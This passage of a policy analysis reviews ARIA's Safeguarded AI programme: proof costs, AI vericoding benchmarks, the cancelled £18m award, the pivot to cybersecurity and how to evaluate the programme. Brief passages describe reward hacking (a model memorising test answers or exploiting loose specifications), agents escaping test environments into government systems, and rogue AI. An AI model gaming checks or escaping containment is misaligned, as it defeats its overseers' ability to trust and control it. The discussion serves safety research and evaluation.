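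The blue team could repair this by making every list expire 10 minutes after the control plane issues it. The time has to run from issue rather than delivery, because an attacker could hold back an old list and deliver it later. The team can then prove that a revoked device loses access within 10 minutes, but only if the controller's clock is right. If the clock is five minutes slow, the thief has up to 15 minutes. The repair also makes a controller lose all its connections whenever it cannot reach the control plane for 10 minutes, which the water company may consider worse than the original problem.

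After the repair, the guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| WireGuard's encrypted connection is secure | The code that sets up the keys has a fault |
| The company identifies people correctly | A caller persuades the help desk to reset an engineer's account |
| The policy is what the company wants | An administrator gives every contractor access to every pump |
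| The devices' clocks are right | An attacker tampers with the time signal |
| The proof checker, compiler and processor work | The compiler turns correct source code into a faulty program |

In the eighth week, the team chooses which of these to work on next. ARIA prefers targets that build on one another. In its example for SSH, the standard way to log in to servers remotely, a team would first verify the code that reads messages and checks users. It would then add support for several connections at once, and finally build a complete server that could replace existing ones.

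### How much faster AI has to be

A separate project is already testing WireGuard's encrypted connection, the first assumption in the table. *High Voltage*, from the software-verification company Galois, describes an attempt to prove that the roughly 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up the keys follow the WireGuard protocol and are memory safe. Galois uses established tools in the proof assistant Rocq, while Math, Inc. attempts the same proof with newer tools in Lean. RAND, a research institute, funds both attempts. If the teams fail, they will publish a detailed account of what stopped them. No result seems to be public yet.

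The effort to verify seL4 gives a rough idea of how much AI must raise a team's productivity. According to ARIA's call, verifying 9,300 lines of seL4 code took about 27 person-years, or 344 lines per person-year. At that rate, 1,200 lines would take 3.5 person-years. Three people working for six weeks, like a blue team in one cycle, provide only 0.35 person-years, so AI would have to make them ten times as productive. A team of two would need to be fifteen times as productive, and a team of four between seven and eight times.

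The answer depends heavily on which earlier project one takes as the baseline. Fisher and colleagues give seL4 two person-years for design and code, 11 for the proof, and nine for research on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. They also list smaller systems:

| Baseline | Lines of code | Person-years | Time for 1,200 lines | Gain needed by three people in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
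| seL4, ARIA's figure | 9,300 | 27 | 3.5 person-years | 10 times |
| seL4, without the research on tools | 10,000 | 13 | 1.6 person-years | 4.5 times |
| CertiKOS, software for running several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 1 | 0.6 person-years | 1.7 times |
| RockSalt, a checker that confines code in a browser | 100 | Under 2 | Under 24 person-years | Up to 69 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty. The parts of a kernel like seL4 depend closely on one another, so its proof does not divide neatly into smaller ones. The WireGuard code is shorter, but it involves cryptography and already exists. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code. Researchers who write a program and its proof together can choose designs that are easy to prove, while Galois has to work out what somebody else's code relies on. ARIA's blue teams may write new components,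 which should make their proofs easier, although persuading people to adopt a new component can be harder.

A tenfold gain also leaves almost no time for work that AI does not speed up. If people spend a tenth of the 3.5 person-years deciding on the specification and reviewing the result, that work takes 0.35 person-years and would fill the team's six weeks even if AI wrote the proof instantly. To keep to the schedule, the team has to choose a smaller target or have AI help with specifications too.

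### How well AI writes verified code

The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues measured how well AI could do vericoding, in which AI writes both the program and the proof, as of September 2025. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

In one task, the AI must fill in a missing program that adds two binary numbers, along with a proof that the program meets its specification. The specification treats a list of ones and zeros as a binary number with the ones digit first, so 1, 1 means three and 0, 0, 1 means four. The program must return the sum as another such list. A script first looks for known ways of cheating, such as an instruction to skip part of the proof, and then the proof checker runs. If either finds a problem, the AI sees the error message and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

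| | Dafny | Rust, with the Verus verifier | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in the benchmark | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Tasks in the main test | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| At least one of nine models succeeded | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Best single model succeeded | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| At least one model succeeded with very large numbers | 48% | 5% | 13% |

ARIA's call gives figures of 82%, 44% and 27% without explaining that they combine the results of nine models. They are still fair estimates of what a user could have achieved, since a user can run all nine models, at greater cost, and use the proof checker to find any valid answer. The results for very large numbers matter more for security, because cryptographic software depends on that kind of arithmetic.

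Dafny is easier partly because its integers, like those in mathematics, cannot overflow. With Verus, the AI also has to prove that sums do not overflow, and an overflow was the fault in the 100-byte program. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean because most of their Lean training was on mathematics.

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Suppose a component consists of 20 such functions and AI has an 82% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. It would have about a 2% chance of completing all 20. On average it would complete about 16 and leave people with the other four, which would probably be the hardest.

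Progress has been fastest on an easier test, DafnyBench, in which the program already exists and the AI restores missing hints for the proof. The best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and the models tested solved 96% of the problems between them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, still uses these results to show progress, but notes that DafnyBench does not fully test whether AI can repair a specification or work inside a large body of existing code. Scores are also now too high for the test to measure much further progress.

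The latest public scores on the full vericoding benchmark seem to be from 2025. They came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best, so the scores surely understate what current AI can do.

### Why proving a theorem differs from specifying a system

The Riemann proof of November 2026 gives a better idea of how much proof AI can now write. It has 17 million lines of Lean, about 35 times the length of the 480,000-line seL4 proof. The seL4 team wrote roughly 44,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 17 million lines would take almost 400 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two proofs use different languages and AI has little reason to be concise, but it leaves little doubt that AI can produce enough proof for a large piece of software. The length is not much of a burden on users, since Tegmark says 300 lines of Python are enough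 to check a proof.

But the Riemann project began with a one-sentence conjecture whose meaning mathematicians had agreed on for more than a century: every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of one half. Experts could compare the Lean version with that sentence. Nobody has a similar sentence that defines a secure water company. The company's engineers have to decide which devices matter, how long a stolen laptop may keep its access, and what should happen when the network fails, and their answers change when the company buys new pumps.

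Even for ordinary software, some specifications are much harder to write than others. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code allows, so Leroy could state CompCert's main theorem briefly. Fisher and colleagues think seL4 took more effort than CompCert partly because nobody can concisely define what it means for a kernel to be correct.

Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a proof about a control plane may also stop applying when a developer updates the code or an engineer connects a new kind of device. Somebody then has to check the old assumptions as well as rerun the proof.

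ARIA can help with this because it is in contact with critical infrastructure operators and offers to connect them with the blue teams. Before writing any proofs, a team working on the WireGuard example could ask a water company what should happen if a pump controller is offline when someone revokes a laptop's access. The conversation might take an hour and could prevent six weeks of work on the wrong theorem.

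## Changing course when an assumption fails

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which now focuses on proving software secure, originally aimed to show that a gatekeeper could make advanced AI safe to use in places such as electricity grids. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a gatekeeper. Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, it cancelled two competitions, changed the programme's director and published a new thesis.

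### How ARIA made the decisions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | ARIA offers £1m to up to five teams to plan the machine-learning work |
| 25 June 2025 | The £18m competition opens |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for £18m proposals |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA explains publicly why it stopped the competition |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second call for physical applications |
| April 2026 | ARIA presents Ammann as Dalrymple's successor |
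| May 2026 | Ammann publishes the new thesis, and the cybersecurity call opens |

In the interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple describes how the £18m competition ended. Dalrymple had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would more likely than not fund nobody. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered that ARIA could abandon a competition so close to its deadline, but quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved it in a call. Unless ARIA had extended the deadline, this happened in September or earlier, about two months before the public explanation.

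A delay in opening the planning stage had helped. ARIA (2024) promised in August 2024 to open it later that year, but it opened at least three months late. If it had opened in December and the later steps had followed at the same intervals, ARIA would have been due to sign an £18m contract by mid-September 2025, around the time its staff decided they no longer wanted one.

The change of director is consistent with ARIA's usual terms. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Programme Directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA argues that fixed terms make directors decisive, and they may also make it easier to cancel projects. The nonprofit would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, mostly under Dalrymple's successor, so Dalrymple had less personal reason to defend it.

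### Whether AI still needed special training

The machine-learning plan assumed that general AI models would not be good enough. In the April 2025 call, Dalrymple proposed to copy a frontier model and train it further to help experts write world models, reason consistently about those models, check that plans were safe, and train controllers.

By autumn, Dalrymple expected many of these abilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, because four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. The evidence in Ammann's thesis includes newer results from METR and the research group Epoch AI. In one Epoch test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

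These software results are good evidence that general models can write a world model as code or search for a proof, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 have since confirmed the part about proofs. They are much weaker evidence about controllers. A model that programs very well could write the code that trains a controller for a power grid, but no programming test can show that the controller will pass a safety proof and still outperform the grid's current system.

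Sceptics say that even if people could specify real-world safety, training AI that provably meets the specification would not be worthwhile. The cancelled area was meant to settle that point. The nonprofit would have compared verified controllers with unverified alternatives, such as language models acting as agents. Without the award, no single team in the programme is responsible for answering the sceptics.

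Rapid progress also doesn't necessarily make special training obsolete. Suppose the training gives a model abilities that general models will reach nine months later. If founding the nonprofit and training the model take a year, the model will be three months behind general models when it arrives. But the team could then apply the same training to the newest model and, if the method still worked, regain its nine-month lead. The award was a bad investment only if general models would soon need no special training, and METR's measurements can't show that for all four jobs.

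ARIA was about to receive better evidence. The application form required every team to choose a measure for each job and test existing tools on it. Teams then had to predict how much their own work and general progress in AI would raise the score over two years. Those answers would have been independent forecasts of what Dalrymple was unsure about. ARIA could have asked applicants for only the technical part of the proposal, which was at most 10 pages, before deciding.

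ARIA's better reason for stopping was that even an excellent team had become less valuable. The high chance of funding nobody was a much weaker reason, because even a 40% chance of finding an excellent team for an £18m project would have made a few weeks of reading worthwhile. On balance, ARIA was right not to sign the contract, but it gave up useful information by stopping before anyone had read the proposals.

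### Whether dangerous AI would stay out of public reach

The physical applications had a political purpose as well as a practical one. ARIA wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. If companies kept their most dangerous models private, gatekeepers could let the public benefit from them safely. But a gatekeeper on a power grid can't stop people from misusing a model that anyone can rent.

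On its programme page, ARIA says progress beyond its projections falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can be used for both good and harm). But faster progress in what AI can do doesn't show who can use it. To test the hypothesis, ARIA would have needed to define which abilities count as high-risk and record when models with those abilities went on public sale, but its explanation does neither.

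"Falsified" is also too strong. In the 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says it would be entirely feasible for the United States and China to agree to restrict the strongest models to vetted organisations. If he is right, the assumption has failed for now but could become true again.

Even if the assumption has failed, that alone does not mean ARIA should have dropped the second phase of physical applications. A controller with a safety proof is just as useful to a grid operator whether or not the public can use powerful chatbots. Ammann still estimates the benefits in areas such as grid balancing, drug supply and clinical trials at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

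Urgency is a better reason for the switch. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA (2026) cites flaws that AI found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and a spying campaign that AI helped to run. It argues that preventing some attacks lets defenders concentrate on the rest. Dalrymple adds that software projects produce feedback much faster than physical ones, which matters when AI is changing society sooner than expected. These are strong reasons to put cybersecurity first, but they do not rule out keeping one or two physical projects, and ARIA did not say what that would have cost.

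### Whether governments would require gatekeepers

According to Ammann's thesis, an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The thesis refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the programme's changes, but Dalrymple does not mention governments in that interview. So this assumption has less published evidence than any other, although it has the largest effect on the programme's aim.

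The reason Dalrymple later gave was a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported the effort at the end of 2025. Dalrymple thinks it is credible enough, whether or not it succeeds, to remove countries' incentive to slow down together. The report came too late to have influenced the £18m decision, though it could have influenced the thesis.

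Better access to chips can end an agreement on mutual restraint even if nobody thinks AI has become safer. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a race that ends safely at 12, and a race that ends in catastrophe at 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 12(1 − *p*), so the government prefers restraint when *p* is above about 17%. If a secure supply of chips then raises the value of a safe race to 20, the government prefers restraint only when *p* is above 50%.

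By the same calculation, the assumption could hold again. Dalrymple accepts that a major incident, different in kind from ordinary misuse, might persuade governments to stop. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Its list of gaps in regulation includes four things that a gatekeeper would need or help to supply: definitions of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, enforceable containment, and safety evidence before release.

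One committee's list is still far from an international standard. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part. So Ammann still seems right that agreement will not come in time for a programme ending in 2027.

The forecast also supports the decision to build tools that companies will adopt voluntarily. But that decision makes the forecast more likely to come true, because governments will hesitate to require a safeguard that nobody has shown working in a power station or a hospital. Ammann hopes that successful projects will still change what regulators and engineers believe is possible.

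### What survives of the original plan

Dalrymple still believes the original design is technically possible. People could keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container for another 20 or 30 years and use it for jobs where they can reliably check the specification. But the political premise no longer holds, and Dalrymple's 2022 estimate of five to ten years now looks too slow, because the method would already have to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

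The mathematics of world models and the proof tools remain, but with a new purpose. Dalrymple expects many well-behaved AI systems and some rogue ones, and wants the well-behaved ones to use proofs to cooperate and to defend against the rogue ones. Dalrymple has also become more optimistic about AI in general, and now puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%.

Ammann's thesis keeps the same tools but doesn't mention a coalition of AI systems. In it, a small group of people directs and audits a much larger fleet of agents, and companies and regulators act on the proofs. Control of physical equipment remains a later goal. Ammann's version is the safer basis for public funding because it depends less on a forecast about how AI will behave. Well-behaved AI systems can use the toolkit too if they turn out to be common, and people will need it even more if they are rare.

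Few outsiders have published criticism of the new direction. The most useful comes from Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz accepts that engineers can prove one customer's software cannot interfere with another's, but struggles to see how any number of such proofs would make society safe. Labenz also shares Hatfield-Dodds's suspicion that a world model only moves the problem without solving it.

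Dalrymple replies to the doubt about small proofs that most of what a rogue AI could attack at present is software, which defenders can in principle make secure. Engineers could defend against biological attack by verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless. Dalrymple also argues, about world models, that the best scientific theories are simple even though the best engineering designs are very complicated. Scientists can therefore check the assumptions behind a proof even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

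The reply about small proofs is persuasive about particular defences. It also amounts to conceding much of Labenz's point, because a verified firewall and a verified mask factory help people survive an advanced AI's actions but do not guarantee what those actions will be.

The reply about world models works better for machines than for the people who use them. Physics can describe how an electrical transformer overheats, but no comparably simple theory predicts when a tired operator will ignore the alarm.

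### What the change cost other people

ARIA paid for some of the abandoned work. Each team in the planning stage had the equivalent of one or two full-time people, so together they put in at most 35 person-months.

The June call from Dalrymple was also open to teams without planning money, who had to cover all their own expenses. Applicants had to write a long proposal, secure promises from other funders and, ideally, provide letters from people who had agreed to join if they won. A founder who had done all this would have had to go back to every donor and recruit and explain that there was no longer a competition.

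Applicants were warned in the April call that ARIA might fund nobody. But their proposals were rejected for reasons unrelated to quality, so they didn't get the expert feedback that teams get when they lose after a review. Newcomers could also ask to discuss their ideas with the programme until 17 August, only six weeks before the deadline.

The nine physical-applications teams fared better because their existing contracts continued. ARIA had planned to narrow the applications to two to four areas in July 2026, so most of these teams would probably have finished then anyway, but the strongest ones lost the chance to build a complete product.

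Cancelling the nonprofit also left the toolkit without its main internal customer and future maintainer. The nonprofit was supposed to approve the requirements for the infrastructure and interaction tools in May 2026, then take over the finished code in August or September 2027.

### A correction or a retreat

The change can be seen as a quick, inexpensive correction because ARIA had committed so little. It stopped before signing the programme's largest contract, moved the £18m to tools that better AI had made more useful, and left existing contracts alone. ARIA also plans a large change to Forecasting Tipping Points, a climate programme, with a second call worth £13.45m intended partly to redirect the programme's funding (ARIA, 2026).

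People who see the change as a retreat can point to the programme's stated aims. ARIA first promised that the programme would work on a gatekeeper to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by verifying critical systems. ARIA has also moved it from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, though the new label is only weak evidence of a retreat.

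The new focus also happens to suit ARIA's new chief executive. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reported Kathleen Fisher's appointment on 19 November, nine days before ARIA published its explanation. In it, Dalrymple cites Fisher's HACMS programme in support of verified software. But Gur approved ending the £18m competition, probably before ARIA had announced a successor. Fisher could have had more influence on the later choice of cybersecurity, although neither Dalrymple nor Ammann suggests it.

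Cancelling the award was mainly a correction, but ARIA retreated from guarantees about advanced AI when it dropped the second phase of physical applications and the campaign for gatekeepers. The retreat may well have been sensible, since a secure firewall that water companies use is worth more than a gatekeeper that nobody adopts. It is also only partial, because the first physical projects are continuing and one of the new cybersecurity projects is about containing AI agents. But ARIA should not count a verified server as progress towards its 2024 promise, and anyone who still wants to know whether advanced AI can safely run a power grid will need another funder for much of the work.

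### How to prepare for the next change

ARIA could have made each of these decisions easier to defend by writing down its assumptions when it launched the programme, with a sign that would show when each one had failed. For example:

| Assumption | Sign of failure | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs special training for the task | General models twice reach the score planned for the special model | Cancel the jobs they can do and keep the others |
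| Dangerous AI stays out of public reach | A model on public sale passes an agreed test of dangerous abilities | Stop claiming that gatekeepers will prevent misuse, and judge each application on its practical value |
| Governments may require gatekeepers | No major government has proposed such a rule by a set date | Design the tools for voluntary users |

The scores need to be based on enough test tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of 50 independent tasks, its score will typically vary by about 6 percentage points from one set of tasks to another. With 200 tasks, it will vary by about 3 points. A director who compares a single small test with a fixed limit might cancel an £18m project because of chance, so requiring the same result twice is sensible.

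The programme also has to settle who may stop a competition. At ARIA, the suggestion to stop came from an executive outside the programme, because the director had not realised that this was possible. An executive in a similar role should ask at every quarterly review whether each planned call is still worth opening. Before the chief executive approves a cancellation, someone else should have a day or two to argue for carrying on. At ARIA, that person might have pointed out that the applicants' forecasts were only weeks away.

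Stopping is easier at a point that everyone has known about from the start. ARIA (2025) planned to decide after 12 months whether its infrastructure and interaction teams would continue. Calls for proposals should have such decision points too, preferably before applicants do most of the writing. A funder could also promise to compensate applicants if it cancels a call within a month of the deadline. Paying £5,000 to each of ten applicants would cost £50,000, less than 0.3% of an £18m award.

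The organisation should at least honour its contracts with teams already at work, as ARIA did. The director should also list everything other teams expected from the cancelled part, and assign each duty to a named person before announcing the change. For Safeguarded AI, that list would have included approving the toolkit's requirements and maintaining its code.

Ammann's thesis sets out some of the programme's current assumptions. One open question is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much work people can leave to AI agents. Ammann promises to keep monitoring this but sets no threshold for changing course. The programme could plant loopholes in practice specifications, count how often each new model exploits one without reporting it, and decide in advance the rate at which agents must stop drafting real specifications.

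## Judging what the programme and the field-building achieved

At the end of 2027, each Safeguarded AI team will be able to say what it proved. A reviewer also has to decide whether the programme's £59m made anyone safer, and whether the field can carry on without ARIA. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes three ways the programme might have an effect: organisations could use the systems it verifies (direct impact), other people could build on its tools (ecosystem impact), and its results could change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is possible (discursive impact). Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, so a review in 2027 can only collect early signs.

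### Verified systems in use

Ammann ranks verified work by how close it gets to real use. The scale starts with toy examples and moves up through components, subsystems, properties of whole systems and maintained codebases to systems that survive real changes and attacks. A reviewer could place each project on this scale at its start and finish. A verified component would be a respectable result for a small theory grant, but a cybersecurity team with nearly £3m should produce something that people maintain and use.

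A good indicator is how many organisations still run a verified component a year after installing it, and how many serious flaws anyone has found in it. The data would come from operators' maintenance records and public vulnerability databases.

A short period without known flaws can be weak evidence that a verified component is more secure than the one it replaced. Suppose people found an average of two serious flaws a year in the old component and have found none in its replacement after six months. If flaws still turned up at the old rate, independently of one another, the chance of finding none in six months would be e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of finding none in 18 months would be e^(−3), or 5%, so a clean record of that length is much better evidence. Even then, attackers may have ignored a new component that few people use.

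Counting installations favours projects for phones over projects for factories. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told MPs that the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca are studying how AI could control the manufacture of medicines in cases where the company cannot yet automate the work. One factory running a process this way would be a major success, but if people still had to control the process by hand, even an excellent proof would not have changed the factory.

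### Tools that other people build on

A reviewer could judge the toolkit by counting the actively maintained projects that depend on it and receive no money from ARIA. Public code repositories show many of these dependencies, and a survey could find private users.

Downloads are a much worse measure, because one company that automatically rebuilds its software 200 times a day can produce 73,000 downloads a year. Ammann wants AI agents to be the main users, so heavy use by agents is not suspicious in itself, but the reviewer should count the organisations that run them.

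Ammann also hopes that verification will become cheaper. It probably will even if ARIA's tools don't help, because AI is improving. To separate the two causes, a reviewer could give the same AI model the same 100 tasks, once with ARIA's toolkit and once with existing tools such as Lean and Git. If the model completed 75 tasks with the toolkit and 60 with the existing tools, the toolkit would account for the extra 15. The reviewer would need to repeat the test with each new model, since a better model might do just as well without the toolkit.

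ARIA's general measures of early success fit this programme less well. Grove (2026) reports in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* that they cover new communities, new capabilities and flows of private money. ARIA told Grove that it had helped to create 15 companies and that nine more had set up UK headquarters after working with it. Steven Chu, who established the US energy research agency ARPA-E, considers private investment the best early sign, and ARPA-E's projects attracted $1.8bn between 2009 and 2016. But an open proof language could succeed without producing any start-ups, and investors might have backed some of the companies anyway.

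### Changed beliefs about what is possible

Beliefs are the hardest of the three to measure. Gur told MPs that ARIA was at the centre of international discussion in its subjects, a claim that is hard to check. Changes in written rules are better evidence. A reviewer could collect standards, regulators' guidance and purchasing requirements, and count how many accept or require machine-checked proofs.

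The count would still not show what persuaded the people who wrote the rules. They might have read about HACMS or the Riemann proof and never heard of ARIA. The reviewer should interview them and, before mentioning the programme, ask what evidence they used.

An experiment could measure the effect of a demonstration directly. Suppose a randomly chosen half of 400 engineers and regulators see one of the programme's finished systems, and then all 400 answer whether a proof could cover the controller of a water-treatment plant. If 45% of those who saw the system say yes, against 30% of the others, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. The demonstration has then probably changed some people's survey answers and views, though not necessarily what they buy.

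### The evaluations that exist

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of Safeguarded AI, or of ARIA as a whole, by early December 2026. Parliament has questioned ARIA's leaders, but that is weaker scrutiny. At the Commons hearing in September 2025, the only witnesses were Gur and Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair. They described early signs of success and the standards they wanted ARIA to meet, but no outside expert gave evidence on whether it was meeting them.

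The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned the same two witnesses in a session that was not part of an inquiry (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). It questioned Kathleen Fisher, Gur's successor, in September 2026, also outside an inquiry, according to the session notice, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2026). Fisher said that, unlike DARPA, "Aria still has to prove its existence", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

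ARIA's annual report for 2025–26 mostly assesses how well ARIA runs. For example, ARIA launched eight programmes against a target of seven, and responded to 96% of its teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days. The National Audit Office checks ARIA's accounts but does not judge its research. An outside reviewer is examining how well the board works, and the findings are due in the next annual report. ARIA has also started evaluating each programme annually to guide its investments, but the annual report includes no findings from these evaluations. Publishing the evaluation of Safeguarded AI would be an easy improvement.

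ARIA's freedom helps to explain why outsiders have examined so little. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA does not have to justify each programme to its department or the Treasury. According to Grove, the founding law also lets ARIA avoid ministerial review for its first ten years, and Safeguarded AI will have been over for about five years by then. Terence Kealey, a critic who has written widely on research policy, complained to Grove that nobody had even attempted a cost-benefit model for ARIA. British politicians modelled ARIA on DARPA, whose success is hard to compare with that of other agencies. Grove quotes a 2019 study by MIT economists, who found DARPA "very resistant to systematic evaluation".

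Independent evaluation need not cost much. BidStats' *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024) describes a government contract with the research company Ipsos to evaluate the UK AI Safety Institute. Ipsos had to propose several designs with their costs, then carry out one. The evaluation had to cover the institute's effects and how well it worked. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contracts register, lists what appears to be the same contract at about £375,000. An evaluation of Safeguarded AI at that price would cost 0.6% of the programme's budget.

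In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set a demanding test for its own programme. The programme succeeds if developers of future AI systems can explain informally why a system is safe to use in unpredictable environments, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. NSF planned to spend $20m on about 18 projects. It required the larger ones to experiment on a real learning system, so a reviewer can check whether each promised guarantee held up on that system. But developers might also learn these skills from companies or other funders, so passing the test would not prove that NSF's money was responsible.

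It is too early for a final verdict, because the larger projects can last four years. The programme's lead researchers met in February 2025 at a one-day workshop, described in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. The resulting report sets out a research agenda but does not evaluate the projects.

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme started well before Safeguarded AI, so a reviewer could already trace which regulators and companies use its methods. Fellowship organisers can also compare their fellows with the applicants they rejected, if they follow what both groups do. Encode, a fellowship funded by ARIA, places AI researchers in scientific laboratories. It had more than 600 applications, and after four months its first 18 fellows had released three open-source tools and started over 20 industry partnerships. Those are good signs of activity,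 but nobody can say how much the fellowship added without knowing what similar applicants did elsewhere.

### What would have happened without the money

The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If a hypothetical fund spends £1m to support 20 researchers, the simplest calculation gives a cost of £50,000 each. But if 12 of them would have entered the field anyway, and three of the other eight leave within two years, the fund has made five lasting additions, at £200,000 each.

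Even £200,000 per person could be too low. If two of the five would otherwise have worked on another part of AI safety, the wider field has gained only three people, at £333,000 each. But the estimate leaves out some benefits. The 12 who would have come anyway may have started sooner or done better work because of the money, and the three who left may have produced something useful before leaving.

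The 12 is the difficult number to find, because recipients who hope for another grant have a reason to say they could not have managed without the first. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out is more reliable. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, which leaves 41 for comparison. Suppose that two years later 42 of the 60 funded lead researchers (70%) work on alignment, as do 20 of the 41 unfunded ones (49%). The 21-point gap suggests that the fund added about 13 people. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 24. The funded researchers were probably stronger candidates to begin with, which would make the estimate too high.

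One funder's money can also replace another's. Open Philanthropy gave $5m towards NSF's planned $20m programme. The gift added a third to the programme if NSF would otherwise have spent only $15m, but if NSF would have spent the full $20m anyway, it only freed $5m for other subjects. Kealey similarly worries that companies may use ARIA's grants for research they would have paid for themselves.

This matters more for Safeguarded AI now than it did in 2024. The £18m machine-learning award ended partly because Dalrymple expected progress from AI companies, and the same question now applies to proof-writing. Companies already produce proofs on a huge scale, so ARIA can claim little credit for the general improvement. It has a better claim to credit where companies have done less, for example on checkable models of drug supply chains or fair ways to set a risk limit.

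In many cases, funding will only bring forward work that others would have done later. Clifford told MPs that ARIA should run a programme only if its success alone would justify the agency's existence. Suppose verified systems from Safeguarded AI save £200m a year. If nobody else would ever have built them, four years of savings would match ARIA's first budget of £800m. If companies would have built equivalents two years later, ARIA can claim only two years of savings, or £400m, which is half of what the programme needs to pass Clifford's test.

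The cancelled competition gives ARIA an unusual chance to check whether its award was needed. It had already paid several teams to plan the machine-learning work, and it could ask them what they did next. If most found other money and carried on, the award was less necessary than ARIA had thought. If they all gave up, ARIA would know that nobody else was ready to fund those teams, though companies may still have done the work.

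### Whether better proof tools also speed up AI

A programme that helps AI write proofs may also speed up the AI progress that makes safeguards urgent. AI companies want training tasks that a computer can grade, and a proof checker does this very well. Dalrymple said openly in the interview ARIA published in November 2025 that companies are "eager for new, challenging tasks". ARIA would release the toolkit as open source so that companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at formal reasoning will also make the toolkit more valuable.

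There is also a safety argument for grading programs by proof. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that sort lists, and grades each program on ten test lists. The model can get full marks by writing a program that stores the ten answers, an example of what researchers call reward hacking. A proof has to cover every list, so storing ten answers would no longer work. But if the specification only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Training with careless specifications could therefore teach models to look for gaps in them, which should worry anyone who relies on proofs.

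Dalrymple's argument covers the benefits to ARIA and the companies, but other people bear some of the risk. A model that can prove software secure can probably also help to break it, because a failed proof often points to the flaw. In the 100-byte program from the first section, the proof got stuck at the step that an attacker would exploit. Defenders have the advantage with new software, since they can run the tools before releasing it, but attackers benefit more when the software is old and nobody is repairing it.

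The size of the effect is uncertain, but ARIA has to assume the same size when judging both the benefit and the harm. If companies have so many training tasks that ARIA's make little difference, ARIA is doing little harm, but it also can't claim to be steering companies towards safer methods. If its tasks matter enough to change how companies train their models, they also matter enough to speed up the development of those models.

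ARIA could measure this before releasing a large set of tasks. It would train two copies of an open model for the same time, one on the new tasks and the other on ordinary programming exercises. Testers would compare the two at writing proofs, attacking software and doing general research. If the first copy improved mainly at proofs, release would be easy to justify. If it improved just as much at attacks, ARIA should consider giving the tasks only to defenders at first. The checker, the language definition and audited specifications are safer to publish, because they mainly help people check an AI's work.

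The people who judge what the programme and the field-building achieved should have no stake in the answer. Safeguarded AI is meant to produce tools that AI companies adopt, so it needs reviewers who are independent of those companies as well as of ARIA. In September 2026 Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Clifford's plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair two days later. McDonald (2026), the science minister, said that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow a handover, and that ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic during that time. Neither the committee's chair nor McDonald suggested in their letters that the appointment had affected Safeguarded AI.

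### What has to outlast the funding

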